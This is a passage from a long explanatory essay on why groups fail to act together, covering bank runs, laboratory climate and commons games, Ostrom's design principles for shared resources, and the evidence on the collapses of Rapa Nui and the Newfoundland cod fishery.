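Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything could start such a run, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, or even sunspots. Diamond added that nearly all the depositors must see the trigger and believe that the others see it, because the number of withdrawals they expect has to rise from 25 to more than 56. A newspaper story could do it even if many readers knew it was wrong, since they might expect other people to act on it. The common knowledge that can bring villagers out to a dyke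 can therefore also start a run. Diamond noted that a bank would be wise to have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street.

Runs do wider damage because firms lose the loans they were using. Diamond and Dybvig believed that runs directly caused much of the economic harm of the Great Depression. But American society survived the 1930s. A real run may also well start because a bank has made bad loans, which is how the economist Irving Fisher explained runs in 1911. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failed bank was sound before the run, because calling in good loans early also loses money.

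A similar pattern could kill people. In an invented example, twenty households can hold a firebreak and keep their homes if they all stay. If any leave, the fire gets through and kills those still fighting it. One car could easily escape down the only road, but if all twenty households leave at once, the road jams and only two get out. No household wants to leave while the others stay, because it would lose its home and its neighbours would die. But a household that expects the rest to leave will leave too, since a one-in-ten chance on the road is better than certain death at the firebreak. If they all expect this, eighteen households die. They could have avoided these deaths and all preferred to, nobody behaved badly, and no household could have made itself safe alone. Doubt by itself can therefore produce a collapse that passes the four-part test.

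### Six players and a target

Real groups often face both doubt and free riding. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied the combination in groups of six players who had €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a climate fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept whatever they hadn't given. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability that the researchers varied between groups.

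| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Average kept by each player if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who gives his fair share in a successful group keeps €20. At a 10% risk, the players do better on average if nobody gives anything, and at 50% they do equally well either way. Those groups may have failed to reach the target because it wasn't financially worth reaching, so they are weak evidence about collective-action failure. The 90% groups are better evidence. Half of them fell just short of the target, although reaching it would have left the players about five times better off than if nobody had given.

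The totals don't show why players held back. As at the original dyke, some may have doubted that the others would give, and some may have left the giving to others. But if the other five will give exactly €100 between them, a player at 90% risk should give the last €20, because he then keeps €20 for certain, instead of €4 on average if he gives nothing.

Letting players communicate is one way to tell the two motives apart, since reassurance should influence a doubter but not a free rider. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment of this type. Groups did better when players could communicate how they felt and what they expected. The genuine free riders ignored these messages, but the more cooperative players persevered better after their group had fallen behind. Doubt therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the shortfall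 in groups that couldn't communicate.

Santos and Pacheco (2011) studied a mathematical model of this kind of game in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Without risk, cooperators disappear no matter how many there are at the start. With enough risk, they can persist, but only if their share of the population starts above a certain threshold. Higher risk makes coordination easier, but a population that starts with too few cooperators still loses them.

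### Cheap remedies

Someone who could change what the households expect of each other would save them without paying or punishing anyone. If the dyke needs all ten households, it may be enough for one person to ring a bell and call out that work starts at eight. That person needs no special wisdom or power, as long as everyone hears and expects the others to come.

Banks have two remedies of this kind. One is to announce that withdrawals will stop after the first 25. A depositor who waits is then sure to get his 1.813, so he has no reason to run and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works less well if the number of people who really need their money varies, because the bank may then refuse some of them. The other remedy is deposit insurance, a guarantee that depositors will get what the bank promised them no matter how many others withdraw. In the simplest version of Diamond and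 Dybvig's model, the guarantee costs nothing, because people who believe in it don't run and the government never has to pay. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the number of countries with explicit national deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their article.

Deposit insurance may lead bank managers to make riskier loans. Diamond and Dybvig left out this possibility, and expected that insurance would need some regulation alongside it. Partial cover also leaves some doubt, since people with savings above the limit still have a reason to withdraw first. Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance is better.

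A group with no government can use a conditional pledge. If the dyke needs all ten households, each can promise to work provided that the other nine do. Signing is safe because a household that signs alone owes nothing. A household that only doubts its neighbours has no wish to hold out for a bribe, although Olson expected members to refuse such pledges until somebody bribed them.

Haggling is more likely if six households are enough. A pledge that takes effect at six signatures protects people from wasting a week, but each household still hopes that six others will sign. The village could instead require all ten signatures and then draw lots for the work. Each household would then expect to gain 94 by signing (100, less a 60% chance of losing 10 by doing the work), and nobody could benefit without signing. But one stubborn or absent household could block the repair. Requiring eight signatures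 would reduce that danger, but up to two households could then hope to escape the work by not signing.

Chwe gave two examples of people using similar arrangements. Callisto, a reporting system that a non-profit was developing in 2015, would let a survivor of sexual assault upload evidence that went to the authorities only if someone else accused the same person, so nobody would have to be the only accuser. In China, families bound their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry while other families kept up the custom. Members of anti-footbinding societies publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chwe, citing the political scientist Gerry Mackie, wrote that the practice, which was more than a thousand years old, collapsed in a single generation.

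### Why a group might have no remedy

These remedies take so little effort that it would be odd for a group facing ruin not to use one. Free riding hardly explains such a failure. Ringing a bell helps the whole village, but it takes only five minutes, so a household that expected it to work would gladly do it alone.

Guarantees are harder to provide because people have to believe them. An insurer that can't tax has to hold large reserves, whereas a government can promise more than it holds because it can tax people later, even those who have already withdrawn their money. A society with no such authority can't easily create one during a panic. Even having an authority may not be enough. Diamond and Dybvig cited the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's claim that the Federal Reserve, then fairly new, may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by preventing banks from suspending withdrawals.

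Public announcements can also backfire. When a banker tells depositors on the radio not to panic, they all learn that panic is likely. If two leaders call the village to different plans, each plan may get too few workers. Some governments also restrict the channels that people would need to reassure each other. Chwe observed that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication, which suggests that they understand its power. If censorship kept the members from reassuring each other, doubt was not the only cause of their failure.

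Perhaps the best explanation is that people often invent a remedy only after they have needed it. The United States survived a series of disastrous bank runs before it introduced federal deposit insurance. The twenty households at the firebreak have perhaps an hour, and if they have never agreed on a signal, they may not survive to agree on one for the next fire. Doubt alone is therefore most likely to be fatal when a danger is sudden and unfamiliar. The households below the dyke, by contrast, have weeks before the storms and can talk to each other every day.

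## The view that groups normally organise and that failure needs another cause

Neighbours who see each other every day and depend on the same water, grass or trees often draw up a rota for using them. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) gathered cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines in which farmers had kept shared land or canals productive for generations, in some places for more than five centuries. She thought that Hardin, Olson and the prisoner's dilemma all described people who couldn't change the rules they started with. Real users of a pasture can meet, argue and write new rules, and she wanted to know why only some groups manage this.

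Her cases are the main support for the third view of collective-action failure, which holds that when a group is ruined, something else must have kept its members from organising.

### Cows and water

In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, families own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture and the forest. A rule from 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines anyone who sends too many and keeps half the fine. Cheating is difficult because the cows all go up to the herdsmen together, and the village counts them straight away to work out how much cheese each family will get. Neighbours would therefore notice an extra cow on the first day, whereas Hardin's herdsman could add one without anyone stopping him.

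The anthropologist Robert Netting, who worked in the village in 1970 and 1971 according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*, found the rule still in force and the land still productive. Haller and his co-authors report that similar Swiss organisations have managed pastures and forests for several centuries. But Törbel's villagers also protected the pasture by limiting how many people lived off it. Outsiders who bought land in Törbel got no right to the commons, and until the nineteenth century late marriage, celibacy and emigration kept the population down.

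Farmers near Valencia, in dry eastern Spain, had a harder problem, because a farmer who takes water out of turn can save his own crop at a neighbour's expense. In 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals met to approve written rules. When water is short, as it usually is, it passes along the canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first. The farmers elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself and who supervises the guards who patrol it. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral and settle disputes on the spot in front of a crowd.

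Records of fines survive from Castellón, another Spanish district with similar rules. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. In each of those years, about 200 were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that the district's 1,000 or so households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, which makes 25,000 chances and a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three in four thefts, the true rate would be only about 3%. The usual fine was no more than a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones.

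No outside authority enforced these rules from day to day, but the communities didn't do entirely without private property or the state. The Valencian farmers' water rights came with their land, and governments at least tolerated the rules. These cases therefore show that a group can manage a shared resource without a ruler supervising it, but not that it could do so in a lawless country.

### Eight principles and how well they hold

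The rules differ so much from place to place that Ostrom didn't recommend any particular rule. She looked instead for features that the lasting arrangements shared, and listed eight, which she called design principles. She described the list as speculative. It was bound to fit the communities she had drawn it from, so testing it required other cases.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies, which together described 77 cases in enough detail to compare. They split three of the principles in two and noted, for each case, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. The table gives the number of successes among the cases with and without each principle.

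| Design principle | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| – and where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| – and users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
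| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| – and are users themselves or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

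All the features were associated with success, most strikingly monitors who answered to the users, but none guaranteed it. Thirteen communities failed although outside governments left them free to make their own rules, and eight failed although everyone knew who was a member. Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles raise the chance of success but leave out other things that matter, such as distant markets that make people less dependent on the local forest or fishery.

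The three reviewers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, though they guarded against bias by following each study's own verdict when it differed from theirs. A bigger difficulty is telling cause from effect, because people who already trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a forest. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that mutual vulnerability among members was what Ostrom's successful groups really had in common, which would explain why they were able to adopt the principles at all. The table also lists each feature separately, so it doesn't show how often a community with all eight has failed.

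### Who pays to punish?

Rules need someone to enforce them, and enforcement is itself a public good. Suppose a household below the dyke fines a neighbour who stayed at home in the repair week. It loses 4 in time and bad feeling, but each of the ten households, including itself, gains 1 in safety. The village as a whole gains 6, but the household that imposes the fine loses 3, so every household would rather leave the job to another. Social scientists call this the second-order problem. It also arises earlier, because someone has to take the trouble to organise the village before there is any rule to enforce.

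The simplest answer is to pay the enforcer. If the household that collects a fine of 15 may keep half, as Törbel's official did, it gains 4.5 overall. In some Japanese villages, young men patrolled the common land on horseback and could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught. The villagers considered this one of the best jobs a young man could have.

A well-chosen rule can also make monitoring almost effortless. On a Spanish canal, the farmer next in line waits by his gate so as not to miss the water, and he has the most reason to notice if his neighbour keeps it too long. Neither has to spend extra time watching the other.

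Ostrom added that a monitor also learns whether it is sensible for him to go on obeying the rules. She thought most users promised to keep the rules, except in an emergency, as long as most of the others did, so they wanted to know how the others were behaving. A user who checks and catches nobody learns that he isn't being a fool. On this account, enforcement deals with doubt as well as free riding, because a fine for one offender also reassures everyone else that the rules still hold.

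This helps to explain why small fines can be enough. Real villages are more forgiving than the folk theorem's agreement among fishers, in which one breach restarted the fish war for good. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the commons, and almost everyone knew it. They took only what they desperately needed, the inspectors kept quiet, and the commons survived. But during a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, when a single broken dyke could ruin many farmers, all the men patrolled every night and watched each other.

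These answers work best once a system is running. Before a group can pay a guard, someone has to arrange an agreement to pay him. Ostrom thought that groups usually solved this problem by starting small. Groundwater users near Los Angeles, whose overpumping threatened to draw seawater into their wells, began with a voluntary association that did little more than collect and share information. That gave them enough shared understanding to negotiate limits on pumping, which a court then made binding.

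### Covenants and swords

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in a laboratory game with the same structure as Gordon's fishery. Eight players each had 25 tokens to invest per round. Each token earned 5 units in a safe investment or 23 − X/4 units in a shared fund, where X was the total number of tokens the group put into the fund. Every extra token in the fund therefore lowered the return on all the others.

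The group does best with 36 tokens in the fund. Each token then earns 14, which gives a total surplus of 324 over the safe investment. But if each player considers only his own earnings, the equilibrium is for each to put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. Each token then earns only 7, and the surplus falls to 128, about 40% of the maximum. The researchers varied whether the players could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another.

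| What the players could do | Share of the possible surplus | Share left after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines they had chosen to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Players who couldn't talk did even worse than self-interest predicts. A single discussion more than doubled the surplus, although players were still tempted to break their promises, which counts against a strict reading of Olson. Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than those who could do neither, because fining each other cost them more than they gained from better behaviour. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to back it with fines did best, but there were only a few of them, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with, since they had managed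 to agree on fines.

The players in that game met the same people every round, so fining someone could benefit a player later by making that person behave better. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed this motive in an experiment they published in 2002. They put students in groups of four and gave each 20 units. Every unit a student contributed returned 0.4 to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. After seeing what the others had given, a student could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone else.

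Self-interested players would never pay to punish, since any improvement in the offender's behaviour would benefit only strangers. Yet more than four in five of the students punished somebody at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given less than average. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. Many students said that free riders made them angry. If enough people are willing to lose money to punish free riders, the second-order problem of getting anyone to punish is smaller than theory suggests.

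But people don't always punish cheats. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported a similar game, but with fixed groups, in sixteen cities around the world. In some of them, players often punished people who had given at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. The researchers called this antisocial punishment. Average contributions were about 18 units out of 20 in Boston and less than 6 in Athens, though players in both cities had the same power to punish. Antisocial punishment was more common in places where surveys found weaker norms against cheating on taxes or fares, and less confidence in the rule of law.

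Students in one city may not represent their country, but the result suggests that a group's members need to agree on who deserves a fine before the power to impose one will do much good. The Valencian farmers had guards they could dismiss and a public court that heard both sides, rather than letting individuals fine whomever they liked. These arrangements made private revenge harder, and they probably explain more of the farmers' success than anger at cheats does.

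### When users fail to organise

Ostrom also studied failures. Fishers in Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, launched half-mile nets from a beach with room for two at a time. They had worked out an elaborate system of turns that gave every net a chance at the best places and hours. The system worked well with about twenty nets. Then a new road and an ice factory brought in buyers, the price of fish rose fourfold in three years, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. A 1933 law should have limited the number to 32, but officials didn't enforce it.

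The villagers understood what was happening. They petitioned repeatedly for a limit, and in 1946 an official agreed to one, which slowed the growth for almost twenty years. But in the 1960s two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to shut them out by restarting the order of turns before the new nets' turns came. This led to a brawl at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets joined the queue. In 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times.

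Mawelle fits the third view well, since the users had good rules and outside power overrode them. The harm had culprits, because the men who registered the new nets expected to gain from what hurt everyone else. The village was not destroyed. The same is true of Bodrum in Turkey, where the government encouraged trawlers and rarely kept them out of the waters where small boats fished. The catch for a given amount of fishing fell sharply, but the total catch stayed about the same.

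An outside power is harder to blame for the failure to settle water rights in California's Mojave Desert. Water users there had access to the same courts and laws that had helped the groundwater users near Los Angeles. But they tried to settle the rights to fifteen basins at once, while disagreeing about whether the basins were connected and whether all of them were running down. Small users quarrelled with large ones, and farmers with industry. Their lawsuit stopped in 1974 without a settlement, and Ostrom thought the desert's residents might eventually pump their basin dry.

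She used such comparisons to draw up six conditions that make users more likely to organise when the government neither helps nor hinders them. Under these conditions, most users agree that they will be harmed if they don't change the rules, and a proposed change would affect most of them in similar ways. They care about the resource's future. Learning about the resource, changing the rules and enforcing them are all fairly easy. The users trust one another to return favours, and their group is small and stable.

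Ostrom put small size and stability last in her list of conditions that help a group organise, although Olson had made size central. The irrigated district of Murcia had 13,300 farms, and its farmers organised a group for each canal and then joined the groups together. In the Gal Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, earlier attempts to organise farmers had failed, but outside organisers succeeded by starting with a few neighbours who shared a small problem. A large group made up of small groups avoids the problem Olson described, provided the small groups existed first or someone has time to build them.

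Ostrom thought the pessimistic models were right about some groups. People who distrust each other, can't communicate or make binding agreements, and care little about the future will behave much as Hardin expected. She cited the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as examples. She objected that writers applied these models to villages where people talked every day, and that governments that believed the models sometimes destroyed rules that had been working. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who had looked after them began to strip them. The government reversed the policy in 1978, with encouraging results.

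### What would count against this view

If the village below the dyke floods, someone who holds this view will look for whatever stopped the households from organising. They will always find something, such as too many newcomers, an early storm or two families who weren't speaking. If any of these counts as another cause, no flood could show that a failure of collective action was enough by itself, and the view would be unfalsifiable.

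The third view differs from the other two only when the further cause is a shock that no agreement could have withstood (such as a storm too strong for even a mended dyke), a power that prevented an agreement (such as a landlord who forbade meetings), or a mistaken belief about the danger. Blaming a lack of trust only restates the view that doubt is enough, just as saying that the village was too large for anyone's absence to be noticed restates Olson's view. Size, turnover and distrust are conditions in which free riding and doubt do their damage, so finding them in a ruined society doesn't rule out free riding or doubt as the cause.

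Stated that way, the view could be disproved, most clearly by a small, settled group that was ruined even though its members knew what was coming, could talk and make rules, met no interference and had enough time. Ostrom reported no such case. The Mojave comes closest, but it was huge and its residents didn't agree on what was coming. Ostrom's design principles are easier to test than the general view, because an observer can check for them before anyone knows how a community will turn out. She did something like this when she classed the rules of three working systems as fragile, including those of a Turkish fishery that had no way to limit newcomers.

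The claim that groups normally organise is harder to defend. Scholars have archives from communities that lasted five hundred years, but few from those that failed in their first decade. Even Japan's record has a gap of this kind. The political scientist Margaret McKean knew of no Japanese commons that had suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons, but villages had sold, leased or divided much of their common land, which fell from about 12 million hectares to 3 million. Ostrom wrote that her long-lived cases demonstrated the feasibility of self-government "but obviously not the likelihood", and she rejected the idea that users will adopt new rules whenever the benefits exceed the costs.

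To find out how often groups organise, an investigator would have to start with all the groups that faced a common danger, including those that didn't survive. For each ruined group, the investigator would also need to know whether its members saw the danger, whether they could meet, and whether anyone stopped them. Villagers who petitioned a government office left that kind of record, but most societies that disappeared left much less.

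## What the collapses of human societies show

An invented village can pass the four-part test because its inventor decides what everyone knew and wanted. For a real society, we have to infer this from pollen, bones, catch records and accounts of debates. The most widely read attempt to explain why groups don't save themselves is *Collapse* (2005), by the geographer Jared Diamond. He defines collapse as a drastic and lasting fall, over a wide area, in a society's population or in its political, economic or social complexity.

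### Seeing a problem and leaving it alone

Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), an outline of the chapter on decisions in Diamond's book, lists three ways a society can fail before it tries a remedy. It may not foresee a problem, may not notice it when it comes, or may notice it and do nothing. People can miss a problem for generations. Diamond's example is soil that had already lost most of its nutrients to rain, a loss that nobody could see, or measure until modern chemistry. A farming people ruined by such soil would have been mistaken about it, so their ruin wouldn't show that a failure to act together is enough to ruin a society.

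People who notice a problem and do nothing are more relevant here. Diamond offered several explanations for their inaction in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a lecture he gave before the book came out, and not all of them pass the four-part test. One was the tragedy of the commons, which can pass. Another was the logging company that leases a forest, clears it and moves to the next country. This fails the condition that all members preferred to avoid the ruin, because the company loses nothing when the forest is gone. He also mentioned poor fishermen who kill reef fish with dynamite because their children need food today, though they know they are destroying their own livelihood. An agreement to stop would help them only if somebody fed the children in the meantime.

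He put particular weight on elites who can protect themselves from the harm they do. He contrasted them with the Netherlands, where rich and poor live below sea level behind the same dykes. After the flood of 1953 drowned nearly 2,000 people, the Dutch spent billions on stronger barriers. Sharing a danger removes one obstacle, since nobody gains from the flood. But the ten households in the earlier example would all drown too, and they could still fail to turn out. Besides sharing the danger, the Dutch had a government that could tax them.

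Several scholars reviewed Jared Diamond's book in *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse* (de Menocal, Cook and colleagues, 2005). One of them, the human ecologist Alf Hornborg, objected to the idea that "societies" choose anything. He argued that neither the Maya nor medieval Japan was a unit that could decide to fail or succeed, and that Diamond underestimated how often people's interests are irreconcilable. If Hornborg is right, very few historical collapses meet the condition on preferences, because some people benefited from what ruined the rest.

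Drought makes it just as hard to check whether a collapse was avoidable. Peter de Menocal and Edward Cook, who study past climates, noted that the Maya, the Akkadians and the Anasazi of the American Southwest all went through droughts far longer than any modern society has faced, and that none survived intact. There is also good evidence that each was already in social and economic trouble. The archaeological record doesn't show whether better cooperation would have saved them, so these cases provide little evidence on the question.

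### When solving problems stops paying

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter had proposed a different explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He thought societies collapsed because solving their problems took too many resources. He found it hard to believe that a complex society would do nothing while its resources ran out, since dealing with shortages is a large part of its officials' job.

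Societies respond to problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals or rules, which Tainter called complexity. The first additions are usually the most useful. Suppose a kingdom's first hundred soldiers and officials save 1,000 tonnes of grain a year from raiders and floods, the second hundred save another 300, and the third hundred another 50. If each hundred eats 100 tonnes, the third eats twice what it saves. A kingdom that has gone this far has little left for a bad harvest or an invasion. Tainter's main example was the western Roman Empire. While it was conquering rich neighbours, it paid for itself with plunder. Later it had to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy by debasing its coins and taxing its farmers until some of them abandoned their land.

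On Tainter's account, even a perfectly united society could collapse in the same way after centuries of successful cooperation. If one wise ruler owned the whole kingdom, each new problem would still take more resources to solve than the last. Tainter added in his 2005 review that environmental damage often appears long after the decision that caused it, so people's choices at the time may have little to do with whether they succeed.

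If the kingdom has rivals, it can face a collective action problem. Tainter argued that neighbouring states of similar strength, such as the Maya cities, have to match each other's armies and monuments whatever the cost. If a kingdom hires its third hundred soldiers only because the kingdom next door did, both would be better off if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with kingdoms as the players. But it arises only if the rivals would attack a weaker neighbour, and an attacker may well count as a bad actor under the four-part test.

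Tainter also questioned whether everyone wants to avoid a collapse. He wrote that societies may abandon complexity that no longer suits them. A farmer may welcome the end of an empire if it halves his taxes. Historians who judge a collapse by its empty palaces can easily overlook him, although he has as much right as the emperor to have his preferences counted.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, seems at first to fit Hardin's argument better than any other place. It is a volcanic island of 164 square kilometres, more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited one. Polynesians had settled it by about 1250, and their descendants built hundreds of giant stone statues. In the popular account, the population grew to about 15,000, and the islanders felled the palm forest to clear farmland, build canoes and move statues. Hunger and war followed in the 1600s, and only 10–20% of the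 islanders survived. Europeans first reached the island in 1722, and visitors that century guessed that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor turned this account into a model in 1998. It follows the number of people, L, and the stock of forest and soil they live on, S, which starts at 12,000 units. With their numbers, the changes in each decade are:

- change in S = 0.04 × S × (1 − S/12,000) − 0.000004 × L × S
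- change in L = L × (0.000016 × S − 0.1)

The forest grows back by up to 4% a decade, and the harvest rises with the number of people and the number of trees. Without a harvest, the population would shrink by 10% a decade. The population grows as long as the forest stock, S, is above 6,250, roughly half its original level. Nobody owns the forest or saves any of it for later.

Brander and Taylor started their model with 40 settlers in the year 400, which was then a common estimate of when people arrived. The population grows to about 10,000 around 1200. By then the resource stock, S, has fallen to 6,250, but people keep harvesting it faster than it regrows, and the population drops to about 3,500 by 1722. The population overshoots because the resource regrows slowly. Brander and Taylor found that on an island whose palms grew much faster, the population would have settled almost smoothly,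 even though nobody owned the trees there either.

The islanders may have failed to act because the forest shrank so slowly. In the model, even the fastest decline uses up only about 1.5% of the original stock in a decade. Someone who watched the forest for forty years would have seen about 6% of it disappear, a loss easily blamed on a few bad seasons.

However, archaeologists now think people arrived about eight centuries later than the model assumes. If the same 40 settlers land in 1250, the equations give about 2,600 people in 1722, with the population still growing and more than three hundred years from its peak. That number agrees well with European visitors' reports, and the model reaches it without a crash. But more than 90% of the forest would still be standing, whereas the real island had lost nearly all its trees. The forest must have disappeared faster than the modelled population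 would have used it up, and the islanders must have depended on it less than the model assumes.

There is some evidence that both rats and people contributed to Easter Island's deforestation. Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals* describes research by the archaeologist Carl Lipo on the rats that came with the settlers. The islanders also burned palms to make fields, so part of what looks like a depleted commons was farmland. They covered some fields with broken rock, which kept the soil moist and added minerals.

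The strongest evidence about the supposed crash comes from DNA. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). These people were probably born around 1800, after the supposed crash but before the disasters of the 1860s. If a population shrinks to a few survivors, their descendants all inherit from the same small set of ancestors, so variants at different places on the genome occur together more often than chance would predict. Each generation breaks up some of these combinations, so the pattern also shows roughly when the population was small.

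The 15 genomes suggest that the population reached a low about 28 generations, or roughly 800 years, before these people were born, close to the time of settlement. It then grew steadily. To check whether the genomes could have failed to show a later crash, the researchers simulated histories in which the population fell again in the 1600s, to 10% or 50% of its size. Neither matched the real genomes, and the histories that fitted best had no second fall.

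They also tried a different measure, the total length of the stretches where a person's two copies of the genome are identical. This ruled out only a crash that left 20% or fewer alive, which is the size the popular account claims. A fall to perhaps three-quarters of the earlier population would be much harder to detect. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues pointed out that the genomes also don't show how badly people damaged the island.

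Other methods leave more room for disagreement. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* estimated population from the dates of archaeological remains. None of its fitted models supported a collapse before Europeans came, but there were too few dates to show whether climate or forest loss had affected the population at all. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It argued that the climate and the loss of palms reduced the number of people the island could feed, and that the population went through declines lasting several generations. The DNA doesn't rule out small declines like these, but it is strong evidence against the loss of 80% of the population.

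In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a program to recognise rock gardens in satellite images. They found 0.76 square kilometres of them, where an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1. They concluded that rock gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, so the population had never reached 15,000 and could not have collapsed from that number. But 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, and their population table uses 760, so the figure of 3,901 looks ten times too high. The corrected figure would be about 390, far fewer than the number of people Europeans met, which means that most of the food must have come from other sources. In the Science News article *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*, archaeologists said that the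 survey had missed gardens on the upper slopes and left out other kinds of farming. The area of rock gardens is therefore weak evidence for either a large or a small population.

Rapa Nui did collapse later, but outsiders were clearly to blame. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

Even if new evidence showed that Easter Island's society did crash in the 1600s, it would still be unclear what the islanders had understood about their environment. Patrick Kirch, an archaeologist who broadly accepted Jared Diamond's account, thought they had lacked a critical understanding of how their island worked. More than 20 species of seabirds nested there when people first came, and the birds' droppings fertilised the forest. The settlers ate the birds until almost none were left, and probably had no idea that the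 trees would suffer. On the smaller island of Tikopia, by contrast, people kept their numbers down, sometimes by harsh means, and made decisions as a community. Kirch reported that they had lived there for three thousand years without losing their forest or their society.

### The northern cod

The northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, undoubtedly collapsed. People had fished it for almost five centuries. In the 1950s and 1960s, large factory trawlers arrived from Europe and the Soviet Union, and catches rose to several times their earlier level. Outside a narrow coastal strip, the sea was open to everyone, as in Gordon's model. International quotas came in the 1970s, but they were too high to help much. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which covered most of the stock, and set the quotas itself.

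| Year | Northern cod, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 810,000 caught, mostly by foreign ships |
| 1978 | 139,000 caught |
| 1988 | 266,000 allowed |
| 1989 | 235,000 allowed, when the usual rule implied 125,000 |
| 1990 | 199,000 allowed |
| 1991 | 190,000 allowed, about 170,000 caught |
| July 1992 | Fishery closed |

Between the early 1960s and 1992, the spawning stock of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador fell by more than 90%. The Canadian government closed the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. It expected the closure to last two years, but it didn't reopen a full commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of only 18,000 tonnes.

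For most of the 1980s, Canada's fishery managers thought the cod stock was recovering. Their target was to take about a fifth of the fish each year, which was cautious enough that the stock should have grown. To apply it, government scientists had to estimate how many fish there were, and they relied partly on how much a trawler caught in an hour. Those catches held up while the stock shrank, because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and the crews became better at finding them. Inshore fishermen, who used fixed gear near the coast and had to wait for the fish to come to them, had been complaining of poor catches for years. In 1986 three biologists they had hired concluded that the official estimates were too high.

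Until early 1989, the overfishing of cod was mainly the result of a mistaken belief about the size of the stock. Then the government's own scientists sharply lowered their estimates. Under the usual rule, the quota should have been 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to avoid closing plants in towns that had no other employer, and planned to reduce it gradually. The new estimates were still too high, so nobody knew how little time was left, but the minister knew he was allowing nearly twice the catch that his own policy called for.

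The fishermen couldn't have solved the problem by individual restraint. A crew that stayed in port would have left its share for other boats, and it had loans to repay. Almost all the fishermen would have preferred smaller quotas to no fish. Crews that misreported their catches or threw small fish overboard share some of the blame, as do foreign ships that fished hard just outside the Canadian limit, but the legal quotas were already far too high.

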